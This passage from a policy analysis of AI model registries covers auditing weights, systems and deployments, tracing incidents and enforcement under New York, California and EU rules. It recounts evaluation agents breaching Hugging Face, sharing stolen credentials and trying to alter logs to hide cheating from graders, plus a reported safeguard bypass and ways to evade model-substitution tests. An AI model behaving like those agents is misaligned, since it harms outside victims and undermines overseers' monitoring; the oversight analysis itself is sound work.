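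Passing the audit shows that the developer substantially kept its promises, but not that the promises were adequate. A developer that promised to test one checkpoint a year would find the audit easier than one that promised to test all four. The auditor may also confirm that the company tested a checkpoint without finding out whether customers are using it. The engrossed text requires developers to publish each new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other details, but not a hash.

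It is less clear whether anyone will audit the registry entry itself. In the engrossed text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks and related reports, and the disclosure statement is in a different section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate auditors, called "independent verification organizations", that have proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations.

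Under the law, a designated assessor can examine a model or a company's controls and report what it finds, but the state does not endorse the findings, and the law does not create a safety certificate for models. If someone sues over harm from the model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The assessor reports to the state each year on its own methods, governance and funding. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

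New York is instead setting up a public evaluator, a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office review developers' safety frameworks (The Paypers, 2026). The centre could therefore criticise a weak framework, whereas an Illinois auditor could pass a developer that followed it.

### Connecting a weight file to a live service

If the registry lists weights, an auditor can make a much more exact check by recomputing the hash of the developer's file and comparing it with the hash in the registry. A match establishes that the developer has the registered file, but the auditor must then show that the live service uses it.

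The most direct method is for the auditor to inspect servers at random and without notice. She hashes the weights as each server loads them from storage, because serving software often splits or rearranges weights in memory, which would change the hash. If 5 per cent of the servers used another file, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). This depends on the developer giving her a complete list of servers, including those at cloud companies. The developer could also load different weights the next day.

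Attestation could provide evidence between visits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recommends trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor that protect software and data from tampering. The processor hashes the serving software as it starts, and that software hashes the weights. The processor signs a record of both hashes with a key that its manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the registry. A registry of weights would provide a way to distribute or verify model hashes, which Cai and colleagues say attestation needs.

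The slowdown from protection looks manageable, at least for a small model. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor, with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of less than 3 per cent, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15 per cent. A frontier model runs on many processors, so its slowdown could be quite different.

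Attestation also requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer and to understand the attested software. A developer could attest ten servers and send most customers to unattested ones. To rule this out, each customer's encrypted connection would have to end inside the protected part of an attested processor, and the customer's software would have to check the attestation's signature.

A mathematical proof that a computer ran a particular model would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but current methods are far too slow for large models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites an experiment in which one proof for a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes.

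### Testing the answers for a substituted model

An auditor who can't access the servers can still compare a service's answers with answers from the registered weights. She has to compare many answers, because models choose words partly at random and individual answers vary.

Gao and colleagues developed a test for this. They sent the same prompts to a reference model and to the service, then measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same token. The test combines three averages:

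D = A + B − 2C

Here A is the average similarity between two reference answers, B is the average similarity between two answers from the service, and C is the average similarity between a reference answer and an answer from the service. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. For example, if A is 12, B is 14 and C is 11, D is 4. To find out how large D could be by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly compared two sets of answers from the reference model.

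The simulations used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. The alterations included compression and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 training examples. It always detected swaps between unrelated models, but detected swaps between similar Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

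In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The test could not show whether the cause was compression, a faulty setting or something else.

Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model. A registry could solve this by letting an auditor visit the developer once, check the hash of the weights file and collect reference answers from that file. The auditor could then test the public service remotely against those answers throughout the year.

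Cai and colleagues studied providers that try to avoid detection. When a provider sent only 20 per cent of requests to a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the provider about 5 per cent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, the test caught compression less than 20 per cent of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version. The 77.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how the test will perform on an unfamiliar model.

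Other text-based checks did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, but the classifiers could tell original from compressed weights only about half the time, the same as guessing. Standard benchmarks were also poor at telling them apart. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17 per cent on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.84 per cent after it. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

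Some providers also report the probability that the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities a much stronger signal than text, because small changes to the weights affect them. But different processors and serving software also change them slightly, and a provider can stop reporting them.

#### Newer tests

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) has since reported better results using text alone. The researchers ask a service for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as choosing certain digits too often. Software trained to recognize these biases can estimate which model produced an answer.

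The number of requests needed depends on how many go to the substitute and how recognisable its answers are. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, q the share of its answers that are recognisable, and δ the acceptable chance of missing it. If the real model almost never gives such answers, the auditor needs about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With 10 per cent substitution, half of the substitute's answers recognisable and a 5 per cent chance of a miss, this gives ln(20) / 0.05, or about 60. If the two models give very similar answers, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, so detecting a tenth as much substitution takes about 100 times as many requests.

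Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 17 commercial and open models, mixing real answers to imitate a provider that substituted another model 30 per cent of the time. With 80 requests, they detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of honest services. Detection fell only to 78 per cent when the substitute was new to the software. These detection rates exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs of models, which Zhang and colleagues considered too hard to separate, in many cases because the models were closely related.

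The hypothetical developer's 12 weight files are also closely related, so a swap between two of its checkpoints could be one of the hardest to detect. A sensitive test could also fail a provider that uses exactly the registered weights. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers offering the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart because of differences in compression and in the software running on the processors. They also acknowledge that deliberate imitation is possible, citing work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to pass tests of this kind.

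For now, answer tests are most useful for deciding which services to inspect. They are cheap and don't need the provider's cooperation, but without server records or attestation, a failed test is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### Repeating tests on a registered system

If the registry lists systems, an auditor can check a developer's claims about what its product can do. The auditor first confirms that the weights, prompt, scaffold, tools and filters match the entry, then repeats the developer's tests with the registered computing limit. Every part has to match because changing only the scaffold can move a score by tens of percentage points, as ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra.

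Suppose the hypothetical developer reports that one system succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The auditor runs 400 attempts, and the system succeeds in 60, or 15 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, chance would typically move the result by about 1.5 percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015). The 5-point gap is more than three times that, so the developer should have to explain it. The developer may have given the model less time or counted partial successes differently.

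Repeating every test on all 24 systems would be expensive. The auditor could start by testing each of the 12 weight files under the looser safeguard setting, where dangerous abilities are most likely to appear. Under the stricter setting, she could mainly check whether the filters block the requests they should. She would still need to run some full tests on the stricter systems, in case the filters affect the model in unexpected ways.

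Outsiders can also test an agent by the tools it chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly gives an agent service a set of tasks and compares its choices with those of a reference agent. The score is the sum of the squared differences between how often the two agents choose each tool. If, on a single task, the reference searches the web 70 per cent of the time and uses a calculator 30 per cent, while the service uses each half the time, the score is (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08. With enough attempts, the method can detect any difference in how often the agents choose each tool on those tasks. It would miss a change that affected only how the service used a tool after choosing it.

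If the auditor repeats the developer's tests and her results agree, she has good evidence that the developer's claims are accurate for that configuration and those tasks. The system could still have harmful abilities that the tests don't cover. She also hasn't shown that customers receive the same configuration, particularly if she tested a separate copy at the developer's offices.

### Sampling live deployments

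A deployment entry lets an auditor find the service that people use. She can open ordinary customer accounts, send requests at different times and from different places, and compare the answers with those from the registered system. Her requests should look like normal use so that the provider can't easily give her special treatment.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) shows why the running system is worth checking even when the weights are correct. The company said three infrastructure faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another fault, in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips, sometimes made the system overlook the most probable next token. Both faults arose as the system chose words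 from the model's calculations, so the weights could still have matched their registered hashes.

The third fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. An auditor who could recognise every misrouted answer would have needed about 373 independent requests for a 95 per cent chance of receiving one at the lower rate, and 18 at the higher. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one long conversation would have been a poor sample. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

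Checking all 120 of the hypothetical developer's deployments with Gao and colleagues' basic design would take 120 × 250 = 30,000 answers. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about six unchanged deployments would fail by chance. The 1 per cent rate that Gao and colleagues used for commercial services would reduce this to about one, but would also miss more real changes. The auditor could then retest the deployments that failed. She couldn't buy access to an internal deployment or the insurer's private assistant, so she would need permission from whoever runs them.

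Even a large sample can't rule out the hidden model changes and rerouted requests that Hadfield warns about. Hadfield adds that an outside tester can't measure how often real users send a given kind of prompt, or separate the effect of a filter from that of training. An auditor could answer some of these questions using the developer's logs if she can check them against her own requests. Hadfield also suggests that buyers might need to verify a model's registration each time they call it. If the service returned a signed system identifier with each answer, the auditor could at least detect a declared change immediately, and attestation would make the identifier harder to fake.

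The access an auditor needs, and what she still can't establish, differ for each unit:

| Unit | Main check | Access needed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | compare conduct with the published safety framework | internal records and staff | the framework may be weak, and the tested model may not be the one in use |
| Weights | recompute the hash, then connect the file to the service | the weight files, plus servers, attestations or reference answers | the same weights can behave differently in another system or on faulty servers |
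| System | repeat the developer's tests with the registered settings | the complete configuration, or a controlled copy of it | customers may receive a different configuration, and the tests may miss some abilities |
| Deployment | sample the live service over time | customer accounts, permission for private services, and logs | rare faults, changes between samples and special treatment of testers |

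## What investigators can trace under each choice

An investigator, unlike an auditor, starts with the damage and works backwards to find out which agent or service caused it. The victim may not know whose model was involved.

### From the victim to the developer

A complete investigation would connect the traces at the victim to a running agent, then to that agent's deployment, the system behind it, the weights inside the system and finally the developer. Each link usually takes a log as well as a registry entry:

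| Link | Log that supplies it | Registry entry that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's traces to agent | the victim's event log and the operator's network log | none, unless the agent carried an identifier |
| Agent to deployment | the deployer's record of which agents it started, when and for what task | deployment |
| Deployment to system | the dated log of settings | system |
| System to weights | the servers' record of the files they loaded | weights |
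| Weights to developer | the developer's training records | weights, for the lineage, then developer |

A registry is least likely to help with the first link. The traces are things like network addresses, account names, passwords and request times, and an intruder often uses other people's accounts. An agent that breaks into a computer is also unlikely to present a signed identifier.

The later links are easier to trace. Suppose a fraudulent email came from the hypothetical developer's model, and an investigator has to work out which of the 120 deployments produced it. The developer's access log shows that the request came through the cloud marketplace, which leaves 24. The settings log shows that the looser safeguards were on, which leaves 12. The server recorded the hash of the weights it loaded, which identifies one of the 12 weight files and therefore one deployment. A deployment registry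 would give her the list of candidates, but she couldn't rule out any of them without the logs.

Investigators can also trace the links out of order. A stolen password on a company's server may lead them to the company first, and the company's records may then show which deployment and model were responsible. The investigation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face followed roughly this order.

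### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had an unusually full record of the incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* takes the main dates from Hugging Face's own timeline. The first action the company recovered was on 9 July, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. Its daily totals add up to 17,613 actions.

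Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". But the company did not know which model powered the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had thousands of recorded actions but could not tell from them whom to contact.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research environment, but staff did not yet connect the activity with Hugging Face.

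On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an account on a third company's storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

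A registry could have contained the server's name, but it would not have contained the credentials or the storage account, because the agents picked those up along the way. If a deployment entry had listed the network names of the platform it covered, an official could have looked up the server name from Hugging Face's records and traced it to OpenAI. Developers would want that field kept confidential, since attackers could use it too.

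A developer registry could have helped in a cruder way. On 16 July an official could have sent Hugging Face's list of suspicious accounts and addresses to every registered developer and asked each to search its logs. There are so few frontier companies that the official would have had only a few to contact. This might have saved up to four days, if the companies kept logs they could search quickly.

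OpenAI itself had much less trouble tracing activity to a deployment. On 27 June, before the intrusion began, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders linked it to a particular evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, a judgement that better registration would not have changed.

#### Which models and which deployment

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an internal research environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. These runs were the internal deployment behind the intrusion.

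Two models took part. An unnamed research model did most of it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things, and only a few staff used it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running here without its usual filters.

Public descriptions of the first model differ. Axios quotes OpenAI's July statement as calling it "pre-release", while the technical report says OpenAI never intended to release it. Dubach notes that OpenAI later said its flagship model, Astra, was not involved. The technical report also mentions a third model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training. In a separate run, that model's agents gained access to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. A hash for each model would have let officials tell the three apart, even if OpenAI wanted to keep their names secret.

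Lineage records would have helped with the clean-up. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family. On 29 July they shut down another of the family's checkpoints, which had been receiving little traffic. With a complete list of the family's weights, they could have searched the servers for all of them from the start. OpenAI also stopped models derived from the research model, and to do so it needed to know which models those were.

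The settings also affected the models' behaviour. OpenAI later tested how often its models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. Some agents also had far more computing power for reasoning than OpenAI's products allow, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the misbehaviour. An investigator who looked up the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have found the wrong filters, prompt and computing limit.

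| Unit | What an entry would have shown | What it would have left out | Logs needed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI's legal name and contacts | the models and the test | network logs, searched by each developer |
| Weights | both models and their relatives, if the duty to register began with internal use | which weights were running, and where | the servers' records of the files they loaded |
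| System | the missing filters, the prompt and the computing limit | who was using the system, and for what | dated settings for each run |
| Deployment | the test platform, its manager and its server names | the agents' escape from the platform | network logs and a record of each run |

The deployment entry would have been the most useful for this incident, but it is the entry existing rules are least likely to require. New York's definition of "deploy" and China's lists both leave out internal use, and McKernon and colleagues' design would not have required an entry for the research model's weights either.

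#### Agents that shared their findings

An identifier for each agent would have let investigators trace only part of what happened. Agents in separate runs left one another messages, files and credentials on an internal service that OpenAI provided for fetching software. One GPT-5.6 agent used a credential it had found on that service to read protected data at Hugging Face. Its identifier would have led investigators to the run that read the data, but they also needed the messages to find the run that had obtained the credential.

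Many runs also used the same login for this service. Investigators could not have told one agent from another using a log that recorded only the login, which is a good reason to give each run its own login. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research runs in early July, after agents had taken over the service.

A registry should also require developers to keep logs where agents cannot write to them. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them. None of the attempts it saw to falsify records of tool use affected the logs its monitors relied on.

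Run records can also help explain why something happened. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. This suggests that the agents mostly looked for outside help when they were stuck. An investigator could have learned from a registry entry that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, but she would have needed the record of each task to see this pattern.

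Most of these details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident looked. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. The identification of OpenAI is better supported than the explanation of the agents' behaviour, because Hugging Face had independently found the same credentials and storage account.

### When the victim hears late

An OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. These dates do not show when OpenAI found out, so the delay could have been in detecting the entry, tracing it or reporting it.

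How much a registry would have helped depends on which of these happened. If the portal's staff had noticed an intruder but not known whose it was, a deployment entry with network names could have led them to the operator. If they had noticed nothing, no registry entry would have prompted them to look. If OpenAI knew and had not yet told them, they needed a rule requiring OpenAI to notify the victim. A list of developers would have given the staff a telephone number at OpenAI, but they would have had no reason to call it.

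A delay this long also makes the later links harder to prove. If either side had kept detailed logs for only 30 days, the evidence from 18 June would have been gone by 18 July. The system could also have changed several times by September. The hypothetical developer releases a new checkpoint about every three months, so an official who looked up its current weights after 84 days might well find the wrong ones. Entries for weights and systems therefore need the dates each version was in use, and the registry should keep old entries after the developer withdraws a product.

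The deployment entry would also have to show whether the agent was working for a customer or for OpenAI's own staff, since two agents with identical weights and settings could work for either. If it was working for a customer, the customer's instructions would be essential evidence, and OpenAI might hold only part of them.

### When another company runs the model

Models from Meta and Google also reached outside companies during tests run by the firm Irregular. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the one at Hugging Face. In the Meta and Google cases, the developer and the operator were different companies, so an investigator relying on a registry could easily go to the wrong one.

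A developer registry modeled on New York's would list Meta or Google if they met its conditions. It would not list Irregular unless Irregular had trained its own frontier model. An entry for the weights would likewise lead investigators to the company that made them, which may have had no control over the test environment. A system entry would be more informative if it covered the scaffold and network permissions the tester had set up, but only a deployment entry would name Irregular as the operator.

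A deployment registry has another advantage when one company tests models from two developers. If a Meta model and a Google model were each involved in an incident during testing, the registry would name the same operator for both, and an official could ask whether the same fault in the test environment had let both models out. A registry of weights would show her only the developers' names, so the incidents would look unrelated and she would have little reason to ask.

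The tester would hold the most important logs, showing which agents it started, what instructions it gave them, and which outside addresses they contacted. If the tester used the models over the internet, the developers would also have records of the requests and answers, which investigators could compare with the tester's logs. If it ran the weights on its own servers, the developers might have no records.

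New York's definition of "deploy" leaves out tests like these. A short confidential entry for each outside tester would cover them, and it should also list who keeps the logs.

### Privately hosted open weights

When Hugging Face responded to the July intrusion, it deployed a model in a way that would be very hard to trace from outside. Commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face therefore downloaded GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware to rebuild the timeline of the attack. The logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company.

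This was a lawful and sensible use. But if that copy of GLM had caused harm, Z.ai would probably have had no record of it. An entry for the developer or the weights would have led investigators to Z.ai, which was not running the copy. A deployment entry would have led them to Hugging Face, whose logs would have been almost the only evidence of what the model did.

Suppose a criminal runs downloaded weights on rented servers and never registers anything. Investigators can use the traces left with the victim to find a server address and then the cloud company, whose payment records may identify the customer. An AI registry doesn't help with these steps, which are the same as for any other computer crime.

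If the cloud company preserves the disk in time, investigators can hash the weights and look for a match in the registry. The hash won't match if the criminal has fine-tuned or compressed the model. If the original has open weights, though, anyone can still download it and compare it with the suspect copy number by number, whereas a closed model would require the developer's help. A close match across billions of weights would be very strong evidence of where the copy came from.

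Matching an agent to a model's weights would be poor evidence of who ran it. If 10,000 businesses have downloaded the model, identifying the weights leaves at least 10,000 possible operators. The match is more useful for working out what the agent was capable of and for warning others who run the same model.

Investigators often won't have a disk to examine. Auditors' answer tests won't help much either, because they require new answers from the suspect service and the agent is gone. Investigators could instead give each likely model the same kind of task and compare its commands with those in the victim's log.

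Suppose there are 20 candidate models, one of them correct. The comparison recognises the correct model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly matches each of the others 5 per cent of the time. On average it produces 0.8 correct matches and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 wrong ones, so any single match is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This assumes that the criminal did not alter the model.

A deployment registry would mostly list operators who had nothing to hide. Investigators could still save time by using it to find those operators and rule them out, but they would have to find an unregistered copy of a model through servers, payments and seized equipment.

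### What New York's incident form asks for

The RAISE Act requires the state to set up a way for developers to report critical safety incidents. In the New York State Senate text, a report must include:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list does not include the model's version, the hash of its weights, the safeguard settings or the deployment. A developer could comply by reporting that agents in an internal test had entered another company's computers and explaining why this met the legal definition. The official reading that report could find three people to contact in the developer's disclosure statement, but would have to ask them for everything else.

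The four items are a minimum, so the state's AI office could add more to its online form. Whether it has is not public. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal is behind a login. The National Law Review compliance guide mentions no further fields, but it advises companies to keep an internal record of when they learned the relevant facts, who assessed the event and when they decided whether to report it. Those records would help the state judge whether a report was late, but they would not identify a model.

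#### Which incidents count

Even the Hugging Face intrusion might not have required a report if the Act had been in force. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident has four branches. Two of them, one on tampering with or theft of weights and the other on loss of control, require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the Act sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests harm of either kind.

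The remaining branch covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so that exclusion probably would not apply. OpenAI found that its models had tried to deceive automated graders, but it saw little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this branch applies, and if a company concluded that it had no duty to report, the state would receive no form.

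The Act also lets any member of the public, including a victim, file a report. Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July, although it could not have said whose model was involved or whether the use was internal. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face's report could have come first, so it would make sense for the office to promptly review public reports that contain technical evidence.

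#### Time to find the answers

A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. If that period had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, six days before staff shut down the last related checkpoint. California allows 15 days, according to Infobae, which would have made the report due on 4 August. The shorter deadline warns officials earlier but leaves the developer less time to identify the models properly.

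A registry could have both a first notice within 72 hours and a fuller one after 15 days. New York lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but does not require them to. Amendments should be dated and leave the earlier version in place. Several public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion changed, and Dubach argues that dated corrections preserve a record of what each organisation knew and when.

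The fuller notice should include the registry number or hash of every model involved, the deployment and its operator, the safeguard settings at the time, and any agents' identifiers. The developer should be able to enter "unknown" at first. The notice should also record who holds the relevant logs and when they are due for deletion, because the Act's reporting section does not require anyone to preserve them.

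Other victims would learn little from the reports in any case. The reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law, and the office's annual summaries, which begin in 2028, will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents. The office may pass a report to other government bodies. A company that had suffered a similar intrusion would need the office, or a body that had received the report, to tell it that the same model was involved.

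## What enforcers can do under each choice

Once investigators have traced an incident, an official has to decide what to order and who should receive the order. A fine requires a legal person who can pay it. An order to withdraw weights requires a registry entry that identifies them, so that anyone holding a copy can recognise it. An order to change a safeguard requires an entry for the system, and a shutdown order requires an entry for the deployment.

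For the hypothetical developer, one order could stop anything from a single deployment to all 120:

| Order | Entry it relies on | Deployments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down one deployment | deployment | 1 |
| Stop one system | system | 5 |
| Withdraw one weight file | weights | 10 |
| Withdraw one checkpoint in all three formats | weights, with lineage | 30 |
| Stop every system with the looser safeguards | system | 60 |
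| Bar the developer from operating | developer | 120 |

A fine stops none of them by itself.

An order that relies on the wrong entry can stop deployments that don't have a fault and miss others that do. Suppose the looser safeguard setting has a fault that lets customers get help with cyberattacks. Withdrawing the newest checkpoint would stop 15 deployments that have the fault and 15 that don't, and leave it in 45 others. An order to repair the setting would cover all 60 deployments with the fault. If the checkpoint itself were dangerous, the official would need to withdraw it in every format, because an order naming only one hash would leave 20 of its 30 deployments running.

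### Fines in New York

New York lists developers, and the RAISE Act's penalties are fines. Under the New York State Senate text, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims can't sue under the Act. The penalty clause sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that neglect their own reporting duties.

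Even under a law that lists companies, a court may have to count models to set a fine. If the hypothetical developer published no report for any of its four checkpoints, a court might find four violations, with a maximum fine of $10 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three). If the court treated the checkpoints as one model with one missing report, the maximum would be $1 million.

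A separate sanction applies to developers that don't register. Section 1428, as reproduced by Public.law, lets the state's AI office charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information uncorrected. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing. It can also charge an amount equal to any unpaid share of the scheme's running costs. These sums are small for the companies required to register, each of which takes in more than $900 a minute. The attorney general could argue that the statement is also a required document, so failing to file it carries the $1 million penalty too.

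Neither penalty section lets the state suspend a statement or order a model offline, even if the developer has not registered. The Act leaves other laws in force, and the attorney general might find grounds for an injunction in one of them.

### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines. *Article 91* (AI Act Service Desk) lets it demand documents and information from a provider. It can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* (AI Act Service Desk) lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

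The strongest powers are in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may talk to the provider first. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a requested measure risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

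Article 93 refers to "the model", and the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the hypothetical developer's four checkpoints share such a run, a full recall could stop all 120 deployments in the EU, even if only one checkpoint is faulty. The power to restrict a model is more flexible. The Commission could use it to ask the developer to withdraw one checkpoint or stop offering the looser safeguards, but it would have to describe the checkpoint or safeguards precisely, and the developer's original notification would not help it do that.

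### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model offline without any registry. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two had the same weights but different safeguards, as did the later 5.1 versions. Amazon researchers reported a way to get past Fable's safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

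Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that new sessions switched to another Claude model, existing Fable sessions ended in an error, and requests from customers' software failed.

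The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence to supply "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person anywhere. It was addressed to a company and named models, but in practice it controlled access to a service. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) refers both to "a single AI model" and to "the affected models". Either count is defensible because the two names share one set of weights.

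The legal basis also left it unclear what the department was controlling. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

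In a second letter on 26 June, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department withdrew the original controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the cloud companies' marketplaces later.

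The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not changed the core model. Instead, the company had added a classifier that recognises the reported technique, blocks the request and passes it to an older model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a success rate of over 99 per cent, but says more harmless coding requests are blocked too. DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments.

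The reported fault was in one system's safeguards, and a change to that system fixed it. If the bypass was Lutnick's only concern, a registry of systems could have let him suspend the version of Fable with the original filters while vetted users kept access to Mythos. (His first letter gave no reason.) A deployment entry that recorded how each service identified its users would also have shown him that an order based on nationality meant a complete shutdown.

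Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the bypass justified any suspension. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. According to Axios, the administration says the company failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had no interagency review and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress it didn't need one.

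A statute could provide a more predictable procedure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let named senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a deployed model. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could grant an extension only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the order against Fable would have expired on the Monday evening unless the government had gone to court.

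### Cutting off a model through its buyers

Anthropic complied the same day. A foreign developer might ignore such an order, and Hadfield proposes a way to enforce registration that relies on customers instead:

1. A developer registers its model, and the registry shows the entry as valid.
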